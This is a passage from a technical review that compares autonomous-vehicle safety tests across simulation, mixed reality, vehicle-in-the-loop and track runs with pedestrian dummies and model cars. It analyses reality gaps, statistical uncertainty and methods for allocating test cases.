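Five of the eight runs of failing tests broke the safety condition, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of safe and marginal tests, 14 (93.3%) satisfied the condition. The exception was a very near miss in a test where the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres away. One run of a safe test came within 29 centimetres of breaking the condition.

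In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed farther from the pedestrian than the simulated one had. The simulator therefore overstated the danger more often than it understated it, but its individual predictions of distance were poor. In one marginal test, the distance on the track ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

### What the 62.5% measures

Five of the eight track runs (62.5%) broke the 2.5-metre condition, but only one (12.5%) ended in a collision. The survey by Tang and colleagues incorrectly reports that 62.5% of the unsafe simulated scenarios led to real collisions.

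The share of track runs that failed also depends on the limit. One of the five violations missed the limit by 6 centimetres. With a limit of 2.4 metres, both tests would still have failed in simulation, but four of the eight track runs would have failed instead of five.

The 95% confidence interval for five out of eight runs is wide, from about 25% to 92%. It also understates the uncertainty about simulated failures in general, because the eight runs repeated only two tests, both from the same cluster. Two other tests might have failed every time on the track, or never.

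The results do support a more modest claim, that the simulator picked out riskier tests. The violation rate on the track was 5 in 8 for tests that failed in simulation and 1 in 15 for the others. If the simulated result made no difference and the runs were independent, there would be less than a 1% chance of a contrast at least this strong in the predicted direction. A team limited to two dozen track runs would do well to use the simulator to choose them.

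The number of real failures the simulator missed is harder to estimate. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated tests failed, and if 62.5% of those would also fail on the track, about 16 are real failures. The other 1,268 tests passed in simulation, but if only 1.3% of those would fail on the track, the simulator missed about 16 more. The track runs don't rule this out, because one violation in 15 runs gives a 95% interval of 0.2% to 32% for the violation rate.

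### Why the track runs differed from the simulation

Some of the difference came from the hand-launched dummy. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues selected four track runs with accurate position data, worked out the actual delays and distances, and used them to re-simulate each run five times. They then compared the car's simulated and real movements using two measures. The Skorokhod distance measures the worst mismatch in position or timing, so a value of 1 can mean an error of 1 metre or 1 second. Dynamic time warping averages the mismatch over the whole drive.

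| | Track compared with simulation | Repeated simulations compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Worst mismatch | 5.1–10.9 | 1.1–3.7 |
| Average mismatch | 0.9–1.4 | 0.2–0.4 |

Since the simulator was deterministic, the differences between repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that such variation makes the reality gap harder to measure but is not part of it. The average mismatch between simulation and track was at least three times as large as the differences between repeated simulations, so random variation in the simulation explains only some of it. The same measurement for two track runs under identical conditions would have helped, because the real car may have varied as much or more.

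The researchers suggest several causes. Errors in satellite positioning could have changed where the real car started. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The simulated lidar produced fewer points, the camera images were artificial, and Apollo ran on different computers in the two settings. They could not separate these effects in this experiment. They concluded that the simulation was good enough to find tests worth running, but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

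They also replayed the data from the six unsafe track runs to see what had gone wrong inside Apollo. In the run that ended in a collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the planner kept switching between giving way and going first.

Two unsafe runs of the same test on the track had different causes, one in perception and the other in planning. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, so the simulated car may have failed for yet another reason. If so, the simulation and track results matched partly by luck, and a fix developed in simulation might not prevent the real collision. These failures are weak evidence about current driving systems, because this version of Apollo dates from January 2019.

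### A virtual pedestrian and a dummy at the same crossing

Testers can also use a dummy to check mixed reality. *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, by Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues, describes such tests from February 2024, when the PRISSMA project returned to the Transpolis track with Inria's automated Renault Zoé and its system for adding virtual objects to lidar data. This time the team kept all settings constant while recording.

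The Zoé met a virtual pedestrian in full view, then one who stepped out from behind a virtual bus. In a third version, a dummy replaced the hidden pedestrian while the other actors stayed virtual. Laser sensors detected the car and started the dummy, which accelerated to 6.5 km/h and was in front of the car two seconds later. If the Zoé did not brake, the middle of its bumper would hit the dummy.

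| Pedestrian | Runs with a logged outcome | Collisions | Driver braked to prevent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, in full view | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Virtual, hidden by a bus | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Dummy, hidden by a bus | 21 | 0 | 10 |

The table follows the run-by-run log, which does not match the summary. The summary gives collision rates of 25% for the visible pedestrian and 48% for the dummy, but 48% equals the 10 out of 21 runs logged as ones where the safety driver braked and prevented a collision. The summary also mentions three runs in which the car hit the dummy, but the log contains none. The counts for virtual pedestrians are uncertain too, because the team judged outcomes during the tests from an on-board display that could lag behind events.

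Piperno and colleagues found that the Zoé behaved similarly with the virtual pedestrian and the dummy. The log is not enough to confirm or refute this. If the car were equally likely to fail in both versions, a difference as large as 4 versus 10 failures in 21 runs would occur by chance about one time in ten. The safety driver also had a reason to brake early for the physical dummy but not for the virtual pedestrian. Once the driver brakes, nobody can know whether the car would have stopped by itself.

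The time stamps in the log give a rare measurement of how quickly the tests could be run. With the hidden virtual pedestrian, the team started a new run about every 70 seconds. The 21 runs with the dummy took 80 minutes, including a break of almost half an hour. Even without the break, runs with the dummy took more than twice as long on average.

### Does the same car react the same way twice?

PRISSMA also ran what it called repeatability tests, which measured how consistently a car responded rather than how constant the test conditions were. Régnier and colleagues report that in 2023 the French testing company UTAC used a Euro NCAP scenario in which an adult dummy crosses from the far side of the road. A prototype by the start-up Nexyad, also based on a Renault Zoé, passed four of five runs. The 95% interval for its pass rate runs from 28% to over 99%.

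A Volkswagen Golf with driver assistance failed the preliminary crossing tests, so UTAC chose a scenario the car could pass, with a cyclist riding ahead in the same direction. The Golf passed all ten runs, which shows that it was consistent in that scenario but not how it would perform at crossings. In 2024 UTAC retested the Nexyad car after improvements to its perception, but measured only two runs, one at 30 km/h and one at 40 km/h. In both, the car slowed almost to a standstill more than 13 metres before the dummy, though nine preliminary runs had given mixed results.

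UTAC did not simulate these crossings. Its results still matter for comparisons with simulation, because a car that sometimes fails makes single runs misleading. Suppose that a car fails a crossing one time in five and a perfect simulator reproduces exactly this rate. One simulated run and one track run will then give different verdicts in

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

of cases, without any reality gap. Fremont and colleagues classified each test by a single simulated run, so some of their apparent false alarms may be of this kind.

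### Simulated and real pedestrians in fog

The PRISSMA researchers also compared how well a standard object detector, YOLOv3, found pedestrians in real and simulated images. They filmed volunteers in 100 different outfits as they walked through a hall with artificial fog, then rebuilt the hall in a simulator with 36 virtual people. For a hybrid version, they showed the simulated images on a screen in a dark room and filmed them with a real camera. The scores below combine precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

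| Visibility | Real | Simulated | Simulated, filmed from a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 23 metres | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 10 metres | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The simulated images gave nearly the same scores as the real ones in clear air and moderate fog. In dense fog, simulated pedestrians were easier to detect, which could produce false confidence. Adding a real camera made the match worse in all three conditions, probably because the camera filmed a screen instead of a street. The researchers had adjusted the simulated fog by eye, so a closer match might be possible in dense fog. Similar average scores do not mean that the detector missed the same people. None of these tests required a car to brake.

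### What a dummy lacks

The adult dummy in the PRISSMA tests is 1.80 metres tall and weighs 4 kilograms, and the child dummy is 1.15 metres tall and weighs 2 kilograms. Both resemble people of a standard build in standard clothing, but real pedestrians vary much more.

Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2025) found in *Point Cloud Recombination* that the reflective strips on a paramedic's jacket returned so much light that the lidar sensor lost points from the darker cloth nearby. The commercial simulators they tried made the strips brighter but did not remove the neighbouring points. A car could therefore detect pedestrians both in simulation and in a track test with an ordinary dummy, without either test revealing a weakness that affects paramedics. The researchers propose scanning human-shaped targets in different clothes and poses in a laboratory, then inserting the real lidar points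 into scans of real streets. This varies the pedestrians' appearance but not their movement.

Movement is harder to imitate. A platform can reproduce hesitation, as at GoMentum, but not a reaction to the car. In the run that ended in a collision, the car braked and then repeatedly crept forward while the dummy hesitated, whereas a person might have got out of the way.

The same applies to some of the Inria collisions, in which the Zoé stopped on the crossing and the virtual pedestrian walked into its side. The car was at fault for blocking the crossing, but most people would have stopped, so counting these collisions overstates the danger. A test with scripted pedestrians can also understate the danger, because a real person who thinks the car is giving way may step out earlier than any script would have them do.

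A dummy's head does not turn towards the car. Experts interviewed for *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* said that common datasets reduce pedestrians to points or boxes and lose such details. People often look both ways before they cross, and someone looking away from a car is less likely to stop for it. If a driving system predicts a pedestrian's next step from the direction of their head, a dummy with a fixed head always gives it the same cue, which may be wrong.

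### Real people on virtual streets

Virtual reality can reproduce some of this behaviour without putting anyone in front of a car. For the same study, 62 people wore headsets in an empty classroom and saw a street simulated in CARLA. They crossed between moving cars, walked along the road beside traffic and used a crossing at a junction with stop signs. Cameras around the room filmed them so researchers could reconstruct their body movements, including their gait. In a 2024 study, Yang analysed how pedestrians moved their heads when they met automated vehicles at a virtual crossroads.

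The headset users rated their sense of presence at 5.6 out of 7, their sense of control at 5.5 and the similarity of their behaviour to real life at 5.3. In a separate survey, 290 people compared paths recorded in virtual reality with paths from real streets and mostly could not tell which were which. This is some evidence that the paths are realistic, but the survey showed them as lines on a flat map, so it did not test whether gait or head movements were natural. Nor does it show that people accept the same gaps in traffic when they know the cars cannot hurt them. The study excluded children and people with physical disabilities, although the system was built partly because data on them is hard to collect.

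Testers can use such recordings to make a simulated pedestrian walk, hesitate and look around like a person, but the recorded pedestrian cannot react to the car under test. For the pedestrian to react, a person would have to wear a headset during the test itself, as in the arrangement that Drechsler and colleagues describe, and the crossing would then differ slightly in every run.

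## The same tests run in four modes on a small vehicle

Fremont and colleagues could not tell why their real car and its simulated copy behaved differently, because the sensors, road, vehicle and computers all differed. Lambertenghi and colleagues reduced this problem in a 2025 experiment by replacing the simulated parts step by step. They ran the same tests in software-in-the-loop (SiL) simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing, mixed reality and the real world, using a model car small enough to drive around a room.

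### The car, the rooms and the two driving systems

The small vehicle was a Donkey Car, an open-source design common in research. It had a camera and a depth sensor that measures distances up to 5 metres. Four motion-capture cameras recorded its position 100 times a second, with an error of less than a millimetre. For the digital twin, the researchers rebuilt the track in a simulator from measurements of the lane edges and detailed photographs of the floor.

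The first room was a laboratory measuring 6 by 6 metres, with a closed-loop track that had seven bends. In the easier test, two stationary obstacles stood in full view on straight stretches. In the harder test, one obstacle stood on a bend and the other just beyond it. The second room was larger and had a more cluttered background. Its track had thinner lane markings, no centre line and a different floor colour. One obstacle was in full view and the other was partly hidden on a curve.

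The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network that used only the camera. It had learned from almost 180,000 images collected over 50 laps by the real car in the first room. The modular system grouped the depth sensor's measurements into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it. It received the car's position from the motion-capture cameras or the simulator, so the tests did not cover localisation.

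A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. In the first room, the researchers ran each real test at least five times and continued until the car had succeeded at least four times. They then did the same number of runs in the other modes. In the second room, they did three runs per mode and omitted ViL, because they expected the new room to affect mainly perception. The driving software always ran on the same workstation, so differences in computing speed cannot explain the results.

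### False alarms and false confidence from one simulator

The table shows the share of runs that failed, followed by the average Fréchet distance from the real car's path.

| Driving system and test | Real | SiL | ViL | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easier | 0/5 | 0/5; 0.53 m | 0/5; 0.43 m | 0/5; 0.27 m |
| End-to-end, harder | 0/5 | 5/5; 3.25 m | 5/5; 3.55 m | 0/5; 0.30 m |
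| End-to-end, new room | 3/3 | 0/3; 3.73 m | Not run | 3/3; 0.40 m |
| Modular, easier | 0/5 | 0/5; 0.31 m | 0/5; 0.32 m | 0/5; 0.19 m |
| Modular, harder | 4/8 | 0/8; 1.37 m | 2/8; 1.49 m | 4/8; 0.84 m |
| Modular, new room | 0/3 | 0/3; 0.37 m | Not run | 0/3; 0.15 m |

The end-to-end system's failures in the harder test were false alarms. In SiL and ViL, the car left the track a little less than halfway through the lap in every run, but the real car always finished.

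Software-in-the-loop (SiL) testing gave false confidence in the modular system in the same test. The car passed all eight runs in SiL, but the real car hit an obstacle twice and left the lane twice. The end-to-end system also passed in SiL in the new room, but the real car left the track there on every run, after about a third of the lap.

With the same network, the simulator was therefore too strict in the first room and too lenient in the second. A team that had worked only in the first room might have started to ignore simulated failures, and that habit would not have helped in the second.

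Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as reality in all six rows. In the modular system's harder test, the mixed-reality collisions also happened in the same place as the real ones, although the lane departures differed slightly. ViL had two failures in that test, halfway between the SiL and real counts, but they happened in different places from the real car's failures, one of them at a different obstacle.

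Path distances of more than 3 metres, on a track about 4 metres across, add little information to the failure counts. If one car leaves the track halfway round and the other finishes the lap, the Fréchet distance is at least the distance from the stopped car to the far side of the loop. The tests in which every run succeeded are more informative. In those tests, mixed reality came 12 to 26 centimetres closer to the real path than SiL did, while ViL was 10 centimetres closer than SiL with one driving system and 1 centimetre farther away with the other. The researchers report no distance between repeated real runs, so some of the remaining 15 to 27 centimetres in mixed reality may be ordinary variation.

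### How the researchers narrowed down the causes

Each step from SiL to reality makes one more part real, first the car's motion (ViL), then the surroundings (mixed reality) and finally the obstacles. In the end-to-end system's harder test, only the change of surroundings affected whether the car passed. It failed with real motion and simulated images but passed once most of each image was real, so the simulated images must have caused the false alarms.

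In an additional experiment with the modular system, the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and detection software and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The car then passed all eight runs of the harder test, both in SiL and in reality, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that perception caused the real failures and that SiL missed them because its sensor data were too clean.

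The real car failed because it detected obstacles late, but its wider turning circle may also have contributed. Whether a late detection leads to a collision depends partly on how sharply the car can turn. The simulated car turned much more tightly to the left than the real one, so it might have avoided an obstacle that the real car would have hit after detecting it at the same moment. The two ViL failures would fit this explanation, because there the perception was simulated and only the motion was real. Failures caused by late detection and a wide turning circle together would also disappear when the planner received true positions, because these included an obstacle beyond the bend before any sensor could have detected it.

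### Errors in the car's movement

To measure motion separately, the researchers sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars.

| Quantity | Real car | Error in SiL | Error in ViL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered at constant throttle | 2.87 m | +0.87 m | −0.01 m |
| Average speed at constant throttle | 0.61 m/s | −0.43 m/s | −0.07 m/s |
| Turning radius, left | 1.79 m | −0.81 m | 0.00 m |
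| Turning radius, right | 1.14 m | −0.16 m | 0.00 m |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | +0.05 m |

The first two SiL errors are hard to reconcile, since a car cannot travel farther in the same time at a lower average speed. The two figures may cover different parts of the run, or one of the signs may be wrong. The simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small on left turns, compared with 14% on right turns, a difference that a single average for steering would have hidden. The researchers suspect that somebody had calibrated the digital twin on right turns.

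ViL's errors are near zero because a real car does the driving and the simulator only copies its position. In the constant-throttle test, the ViL path differed from the real one by about a millimetre. Two separate drives by an inexpensive model car would be unlikely to match that closely, so the figure probably measures how closely the virtual copy follows the tracked car. It is evidence that the tracking works, but it doesn't test whether ViL can independently predict how a car will move.

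The exception was braking, where ViL overstated the distance by 5 centimetres, or 28%. SiL was off by only 2 centimetres on average, though its error varied more. A delay in the loop could explain the extra 5 centimetres, which the car would cover in 0.12 seconds at its approach speed of 0.43 metres per second. At 50 km/h, the same delay would add 1.7 metres.

### Errors in the images and distances

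Mixed-reality images were much closer to the real ones than simulated images were. On the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, the score rose from 0.21 in simulation to 0.93 in mixed reality for scenes with obstacles, and from 0.23 to 0.81 for scenes with lane markings. The average depth error fell from about 11 to 4 centimetres.

Part of this improvement is also built in, because most of a mixed-reality image is the real image. A stricter check is whether the inserted object is in the right place. The researchers drew boxes around the real and virtual obstacles and calculated

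*intersection over union = area inside both boxes / area inside either box.*

A score of 1 means the boxes coincide, and 0 means they do not overlap. With one obstacle straight ahead, the score stayed between 0.68 and 0.90. With two obstacles side by side, it fell from 0.75 at a distance of 40 centimetres to 0.29 at 160 centimetres, probably because the simulated camera did not reproduce the distortion near the edges of the real lens. This mismatch matters for the harder test because an obstacle on a bend first appears near the edge of the image.

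### What so few runs can support

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a contrast at least as strong as the observed one would arise by chance if the mode made no difference. For the modular system's harder test, there were four failures in 16 runs, and all four were among the eight real ones. The two-sided probability is

*p = 2 × C(8, 4) / C(16, 4) = 2 × 70 / 1,820 ≈ 0.08,*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Researchers usually ask for less than 0.05. The experiment with true obstacle positions has the same weakness, because it also compares four real failures in eight runs with none in eight.

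The evidence for a difference is much stronger in the end-to-end system's harder test (*p* ≈ 0.008). In the new room, SiL and reality disagreed completely, but *p* is still 0.10, the lowest value possible with three runs in each mode. For the modular system, the difference between ViL (2/8) and reality (4/8) is also not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.61).

The exact match between mixed reality and reality in that test was partly luck. Even if the car had a 50% chance of failing in both modes, two sets of eight runs would contain the same number of failures only about one time in five. The researchers also stopped the real runs at the fourth success, so the eighth run was bound to be a success. Correcting for this raises the estimated failure rate slightly, from four in eight to four in seven.

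These calculations assume that the runs are independent, and they cover only one car at a few fixed obstacles. The end-to-end car's five failures in SiL could all be the same mistake at the same bend. More runs would give a better estimate of how often that mistake happens there, but would not show how the simulator performs at other bends.

The match in the new room is also weaker evidence for mixed reality than it seems. The real car failed there because the network was unfamiliar with the room, and in mixed reality the camera filmed that same room. The failures were lane departures, so the simulated obstacles may have had little to do with them. The modular system's harder test is a better trial of mixed reality because the obstacles caused trouble, but its counts are uncertain.

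The end-to-end network had learned only from real images of the first room, which put simulation at a disadvantage because the simulator's images looked quite different. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider this setup representative because developers train driving systems on real data, but they acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have enlarged the gap. Adding simulated images to the training data might have removed the false alarms without making the simulator more realistic. The failure counts therefore apply only to this combination of network, training data and simulator, and are not a general error rate for SiL.

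### Whether a small car can stand in for a full-size one

All the obstacles were stationary and the speeds were low, so a delay hardly shifted the virtual obstacles from where they should have appeared. At 0.61 metres per second, the model car travels 3 centimetres in the 50 milliseconds between two camera images, compared with 70 centimetres for a car at 50 km/h. The motion-capture system was also far more precise than satellite positioning on an outdoor track. The experiment therefore avoided much of what makes full-size mixed reality difficult, and its favourable result for mixed reality may not hold at road speeds.

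The movement errors also can't be applied to full-size cars as percentages, because the small vehicle's suspension, weight distribution and braking are different. Developers of full-size cars often have a better vehicle model than the one used here, but higher speeds make the remaining errors more serious.

Very little research has examined whether a small vehicle or robot is a valid substitute for a full-size vehicle. In their 2026 survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only one that did. Small vehicles appeared in nine of the studies and full-size vehicles in 76. The researchers warn that physical driving on a small platform does not by itself show that a result transfers.

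The small-vehicle method applies to full-size vehicles more readily than the measurements do. A team testing a full-size vehicle can replace motion, surroundings and obstacles one at a time to see which change alters the test result. The experiment shows that one simulator can produce both false alarms and missed failures, and this doesn't depend on the vehicle's size. Some full-size evidence also supports the importance of images, since better images alone removed the false alarms in the Munich experiment by Jannussi and colleagues.

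*Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) describes another way to separate perception from motion when testing the driver-assistance software openpilot. Besides SiL and ViL on a dynamometer, the researchers ran tests in which the simulated car followed a fixed path whatever the software decided, so these tests covered only perception. They considered ViL by far the most realistic in vehicle response, but also the slowest and most expensive.

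### Full-size cars compared in two modes

No study of full-size vehicles covered here repeats the four-mode experiment, but some compare one intermediate mode with real driving. The AD-VILS platform is an early example. According to the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, its car, positioning and control hardware are real, while the traffic and perception inputs are simulated, so it counts as ViL here. *A Reliability Evaluation Methodology for X-in-the-Loop Simulation in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Oh, Cho and Yoo, 2024) proposes a way to evaluate such platforms.

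*XILS Credibility Assessment and Scenario Representativeness Methodology Based on Geometric Similarity Analysis* (2025), from Kookmin University in Seoul, builds on that work. A Hyundai Kona drove six scenarios at three speeds, with five real runs and five ViL runs of each. Two scenarios tested mainly steering, two tested speed control and two combined them. The researchers compared recordings of quantities such as speed and steering angle with the score

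*agreement = [r + (1 − e) + (1 − g)] / 3,*

where *r* is the correlation between two recordings, *e* is the sum of their differences relative to the size of the reference recording, and *g* combines errors in magnitude and timing. Identical recordings score 1.

Agreement between ViL and reality fell as speed rose in every scenario, and it was lowest when the car had to steer and control its speed together. In one of these combined scenarios at the highest speed, real runs scored 0.81 when compared with each other and 0.68 when compared with ViL runs. The difference between the modes therefore exceeds the normal variation between real drives, a baseline that the model-car paths lacked.

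Poor control of the test can cause part of an apparent reality gap. In an earlier study, agreement on sideways acceleration was 71.8%, below the required 76.3%. The Kookmin researchers raised it to about 88%, which they attribute to starting manoeuvres such as lane changes automatically instead of by hand.

They also found that ViL runs resembled each other more closely than real runs did, and counted this in favour of ViL. The difference was largest for the sideways distance to the other vehicle, where real recordings contained sensor errors and differences in starting position. A consistent starting position makes a test more controllable, but removing sensor errors can make it less realistic, since perception errors contributed to the modular system's real failures in the model-car experiment.

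The study concludes that a platform can be assessed at one representative speed. This is risky because agreement fell as speed increased, and the researchers derived the threshold for "similar enough" from the same data. They also compared recordings rather than pass/fail results, so one cannot tell from a score of 0.68 whether the car would pass in one mode and fail in the other.

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared mixed-reality tests of full-size cars at Tongji University in Shanghai with real drives in five situations, from car following to a junction without traffic lights. The real cars receive the positions of virtual vehicles as data, so these tests do not cover perception. Correlations with the real drives were between 0.985 and 0.993, but the movements oscillated more in mixed reality. The researchers attribute this mainly to delay and simplified models of the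 surrounding vehicles.

These correlations probably make the platform look more accurate than it is. Before comparing the recordings, Cui and colleagues stretched and compressed them in time so that similar movements lined up. This is a sensible way to compare the shape of two drives, but it removes some of the timing error that a delay causes. A car that brakes half a second late could still score well, even if the delay would make it hit a pedestrian.

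Another test suggests that differences in motion may be more than a minor part of the gap between simulation and reality. Three real and three virtual cars crossed a junction while software coordinated their movements. One real car slowed more gently than it had in simulation, and a second car responded with an emergency stop in the middle of the junction. All six crossed safely, but the simulation had not predicted the stop. Tests with stationary obstacles cannot reveal this kind of error, because the obstacles do not react when a car brakes differently from its model.

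## Choosing and combining test modes

The sensible rule is to run each test case in the cheapest mode whose result is still valid for the question being asked. For example, a simulation that omits brake delay may be good enough for steady car following but not for an emergency stop.

Steimle and colleagues favour simulation wherever it is valid, partly because tests can start before a prototype exists. They also argue that engineers cannot choose the test mode for every test case by hand. In one analysis they cite, an example set of scenarios produced 10³¹ possible test cases. A method for reducing that number still left 120 million, which would take one engineer about 230 years at a minute each.

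### Assigning a test to a test bench

Instead of choosing a mode, Steimle and colleagues choose a configuration, meaning a particular combination of vehicle model, sensor models and hardware on a particular test bench. Their method has eight steps:

1. Exclude every bench that cannot run the system under test.
2. Estimate what the test will demand, such as the hardest braking, and compare it with each component's validity domain, the range in which the component is accurate enough.
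3. Combine the valid components into complete configurations, checking that they fit together and that connecting them does not introduce harmful delays.
4. Give each configuration a cost score.
5. Choose the configuration with the lowest score.
6. Run the test.
7. Check whether any component left its validity domain during the run.
8. If one did, discard the result, correct the estimate and return to step 2.

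The cost score adds up the components' scores on criteria such as time and money, with weights that sum to 1:

*cost = Σ over components [ Σ over criteria (weight × score) ].*

Steimle and colleagues illustrate the method with a motorway system that runs on its real control computer. The subject vehicle is driving at 120 km/h when another car cuts in 20 metres ahead. They rule out a SiL bench because it cannot connect to the computer. The remaining options are a test vehicle, with a cost score of 8, and a HiL bench. The bench has a cost score of 3 with a simple vehicle model, which is valid for sideways accelerations up to 3 m/s², and 4 with a detailed model, which is valid up to 8 m/s².

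The engineers expect the car to brake gently and stay in its lane, so they choose the simple model. But during the run, the car swerves into the next lane and reaches an acceleration of 3.5 m/s². The result is invalid whether or not the car avoided a collision. Once the engineers correct the requirement, the simple model no longer qualifies, and the detailed one is the cheapest valid choice.

The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Steimle and colleagues acknowledge that accepted measures of validity exist for some vehicle models but not for most sensor models, so experts have to judge validity. Accepting only objective evidence would rule out most simulated components. The check in step 7 is also easier for motion than for perception, because a program can detect that a car has exceeded 3 m/s² but may not detect that a simulated pedestrian in dark clothing was too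 easy to see.

### A following test and a crossing test

The following table applies the method to two tests, again with invented cost scores. In the first, the vehicle ahead slows gently in daylight. In the second, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at dusk.

| | Car following | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the planner keep a safe gap? | Does the complete car stop in time? |
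| What has to be valid | Braking up to 2 m/s², distance and speed of the leader | Braking up to 8 m/s², detection of a partly hidden person in poor light |
| SiL (cost 1) | Valid | Not valid: camera model checked only in daylight |
| Mixed reality (cost 5) | Valid | Not valid: headlamp light on the virtual pedestrian not checked |
| Closed course with dummy (cost 8) | Valid | Valid for a pedestrian who does not react |
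| Choice | SiL | Closed course |

The choice of test mode depends as much on the question as on the scenario. If the team only wanted to know whether the planner brakes once it has the pedestrian's position, the camera model would not matter. Mixed reality with an object list would be enough, and so would SiL if its brake model were valid up to 8 m/s².

The next test could also need a more expensive configuration. For example, if the brake model is valid only up to 3 m/s² and the simulated car unexpectedly brakes at 5 m/s², the team has to repeat the test with a better model or a real car.

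The method assumes that all the components already exist, so a team that still has to build and validate a simulator should add that cost to the score.

### How SUNRISE allocates tests

The European research project SUNRISE developed a framework for showing that an automated vehicle is safe. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The framework turns scenarios from databases into specific test cases, assigns them to test environments, runs them and uses the results in a safety argument. If the argument has gaps, the process returns to selecting test cases.

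A scenario's completeness, criticality and complexity can guide the choice of test mode. Completeness is whether the description contains everything the test environment needs, criticality is how dangerous the situation is, and complexity is how much it demands of the vehicle. de Gelder and colleagues suggest that a highly critical scenario may be better suited to simulation, where nobody can get hurt. This is safer, but the results may be less valid, because vehicle models tend to be least reliable during hard braking and sudden swerves.

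Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, automated part of the allocation. ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Their program compares a list of the conditions that a test requires with a list of those that an environment can provide. It also compares four grades from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

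- how well the environment protects people from hazards
- how complex a test it can handle
- how closely it reproduces real conditions
- how closely the tested system resembles the production version.

An environment qualifies only if it meets every requirement, so a high grade for safety cannot make up for a low one for realism. The program lists the suitable environments but leaves out cost and scheduling, so the tester still has to pick the cheapest.

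The researchers tried the program on a truck that reverses to a loading dock while a fixed camera watches the area behind it. A low sun can dazzle the camera. The CARLA simulator lets a tester position the sun but does not reproduce the glare reliably. The researchers therefore lowered CARLA's grade for the tested system from 2 to 1 whenever the sun was no more than 10 degrees above the horizon and within a certain range of directions. With this change, the program rejected CARLA for the glare test and accepted a set-up with a scale-model truck.

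This example shows why a single grade for a whole simulator is too coarse. It also shows that the program cannot discover a weakness by itself, since somebody had to know about the glare and write the rule. The comparison is also flawed because it checks only that the required number is no greater than the available one. This works for a maximum speed, but it would wrongly treat a site that never gets colder than −10 °C as suitable for a test at −30 °C.

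Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, extended the docking example. They planned to run ordinary manoeuvres mainly in simulation and check extreme ones physically. They ran 200 scenarios in CARLA with different starting positions and angles, then 17 with a 1:14-scale truck, one from the centre of the starting area and 16 from its corners.

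They also repeated the central manoeuvre 50 times in simulation and 10 times with the model. Multiplying the model's errors by 14 allows a rough comparison:

| Final position of the trailer | Simulation | Model truck, scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Average sideways error | 20 cm | 25 cm |
| Range of sideways errors | 3 cm | 60 cm |
| Average lengthwise error | 27 cm | 4 cm |
| Range of lengthwise errors | 40 cm | 104 cm |

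The average sideways errors agree, but the model truck's errors varied far more. Some of that variation may come from satellite positioning, since a 1-centimetre positioning error becomes 14 centimetres at full size. The researchers attribute the larger lengthwise error in simulation to the full-size truck's greater momentum. They used human-driven manoeuvres with a real truck to help define the scenario, but no full-size truck drove the tests automatically, so the results cannot show which environment was closer to reality. The demonstration also assessed whether the environments were suitable for testing object detection, but it did not test detection itself, so those tests still have to be done.

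### From simulation to the road and back

In most combined approaches, a team searches thousands of cases in simulation, confirms a selection on a track or in mixed reality, and then observes the car on public roads. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), simulation comes first because it covers many scenarios quickly and safely, and physical tests follow to validate the models and complement the simulated results. Fremont and colleagues followed the first two steps in their pedestrian-crossing tests.

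Results from the road should then be used to improve simulated tests. *In the Driver's Seat*, an interview study, describes companies that use data from vehicles in operation to add scenarios and extend their regression tests, which check that new software hasn't broken existing functions. For example, a near miss on the road can become a simulated test that every later version has to pass.

Adding a scenario does not correct the simulator, however. If the real car needed 14 metres to stop and its simulated copy needed only 12, engineers also have to find the cause and change the model. They should then check the new model on track runs not used to adjust it, because some of He and colleagues' fitted models performed poorly on new drives.

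### Failures that never reach the track

Choosing track tests from simulated failures creates a selection bias, because failures that the simulator cannot produce will never be chosen.

Suppose a team simulates 10,000 pedestrian crossings, 100 of which the real car would fail. The simulator reproduces 60 of these failures but misses the other 40 because it makes dark clothing too easy to detect. It also produces 40 false alarms. The team repeats all 100 simulated failures on the track and confirms 60. It fixes those faults and the car passes the repeated tests, but the 40 failures with dark clothing remain.

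The 60% confirmation rate measures only false alarms, so it would be the same even if the simulator had missed 400 failures. To measure how often the simulator misses failures, the team also has to repeat on the track some of the tests that the vehicle passed in simulation.

Choosing those passes at random is unbiased but inefficient. With 40 hidden failures among 9,900 passes, 100 random track tests have about a one-in-three chance of finding any. If the team suspects the clothing model and draws its 100 tests from the 1,000 passes with dark clothing, the chance rises to about 98%, provided all 40 failures are among them. Comparing real and simulated sensor data can show which passes to test. A small random sample is still worthwhile because the team's suspicion may be wrong.

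Fremont and colleagues found one very near miss only because they also staged crossings that the car had passed in simulation.

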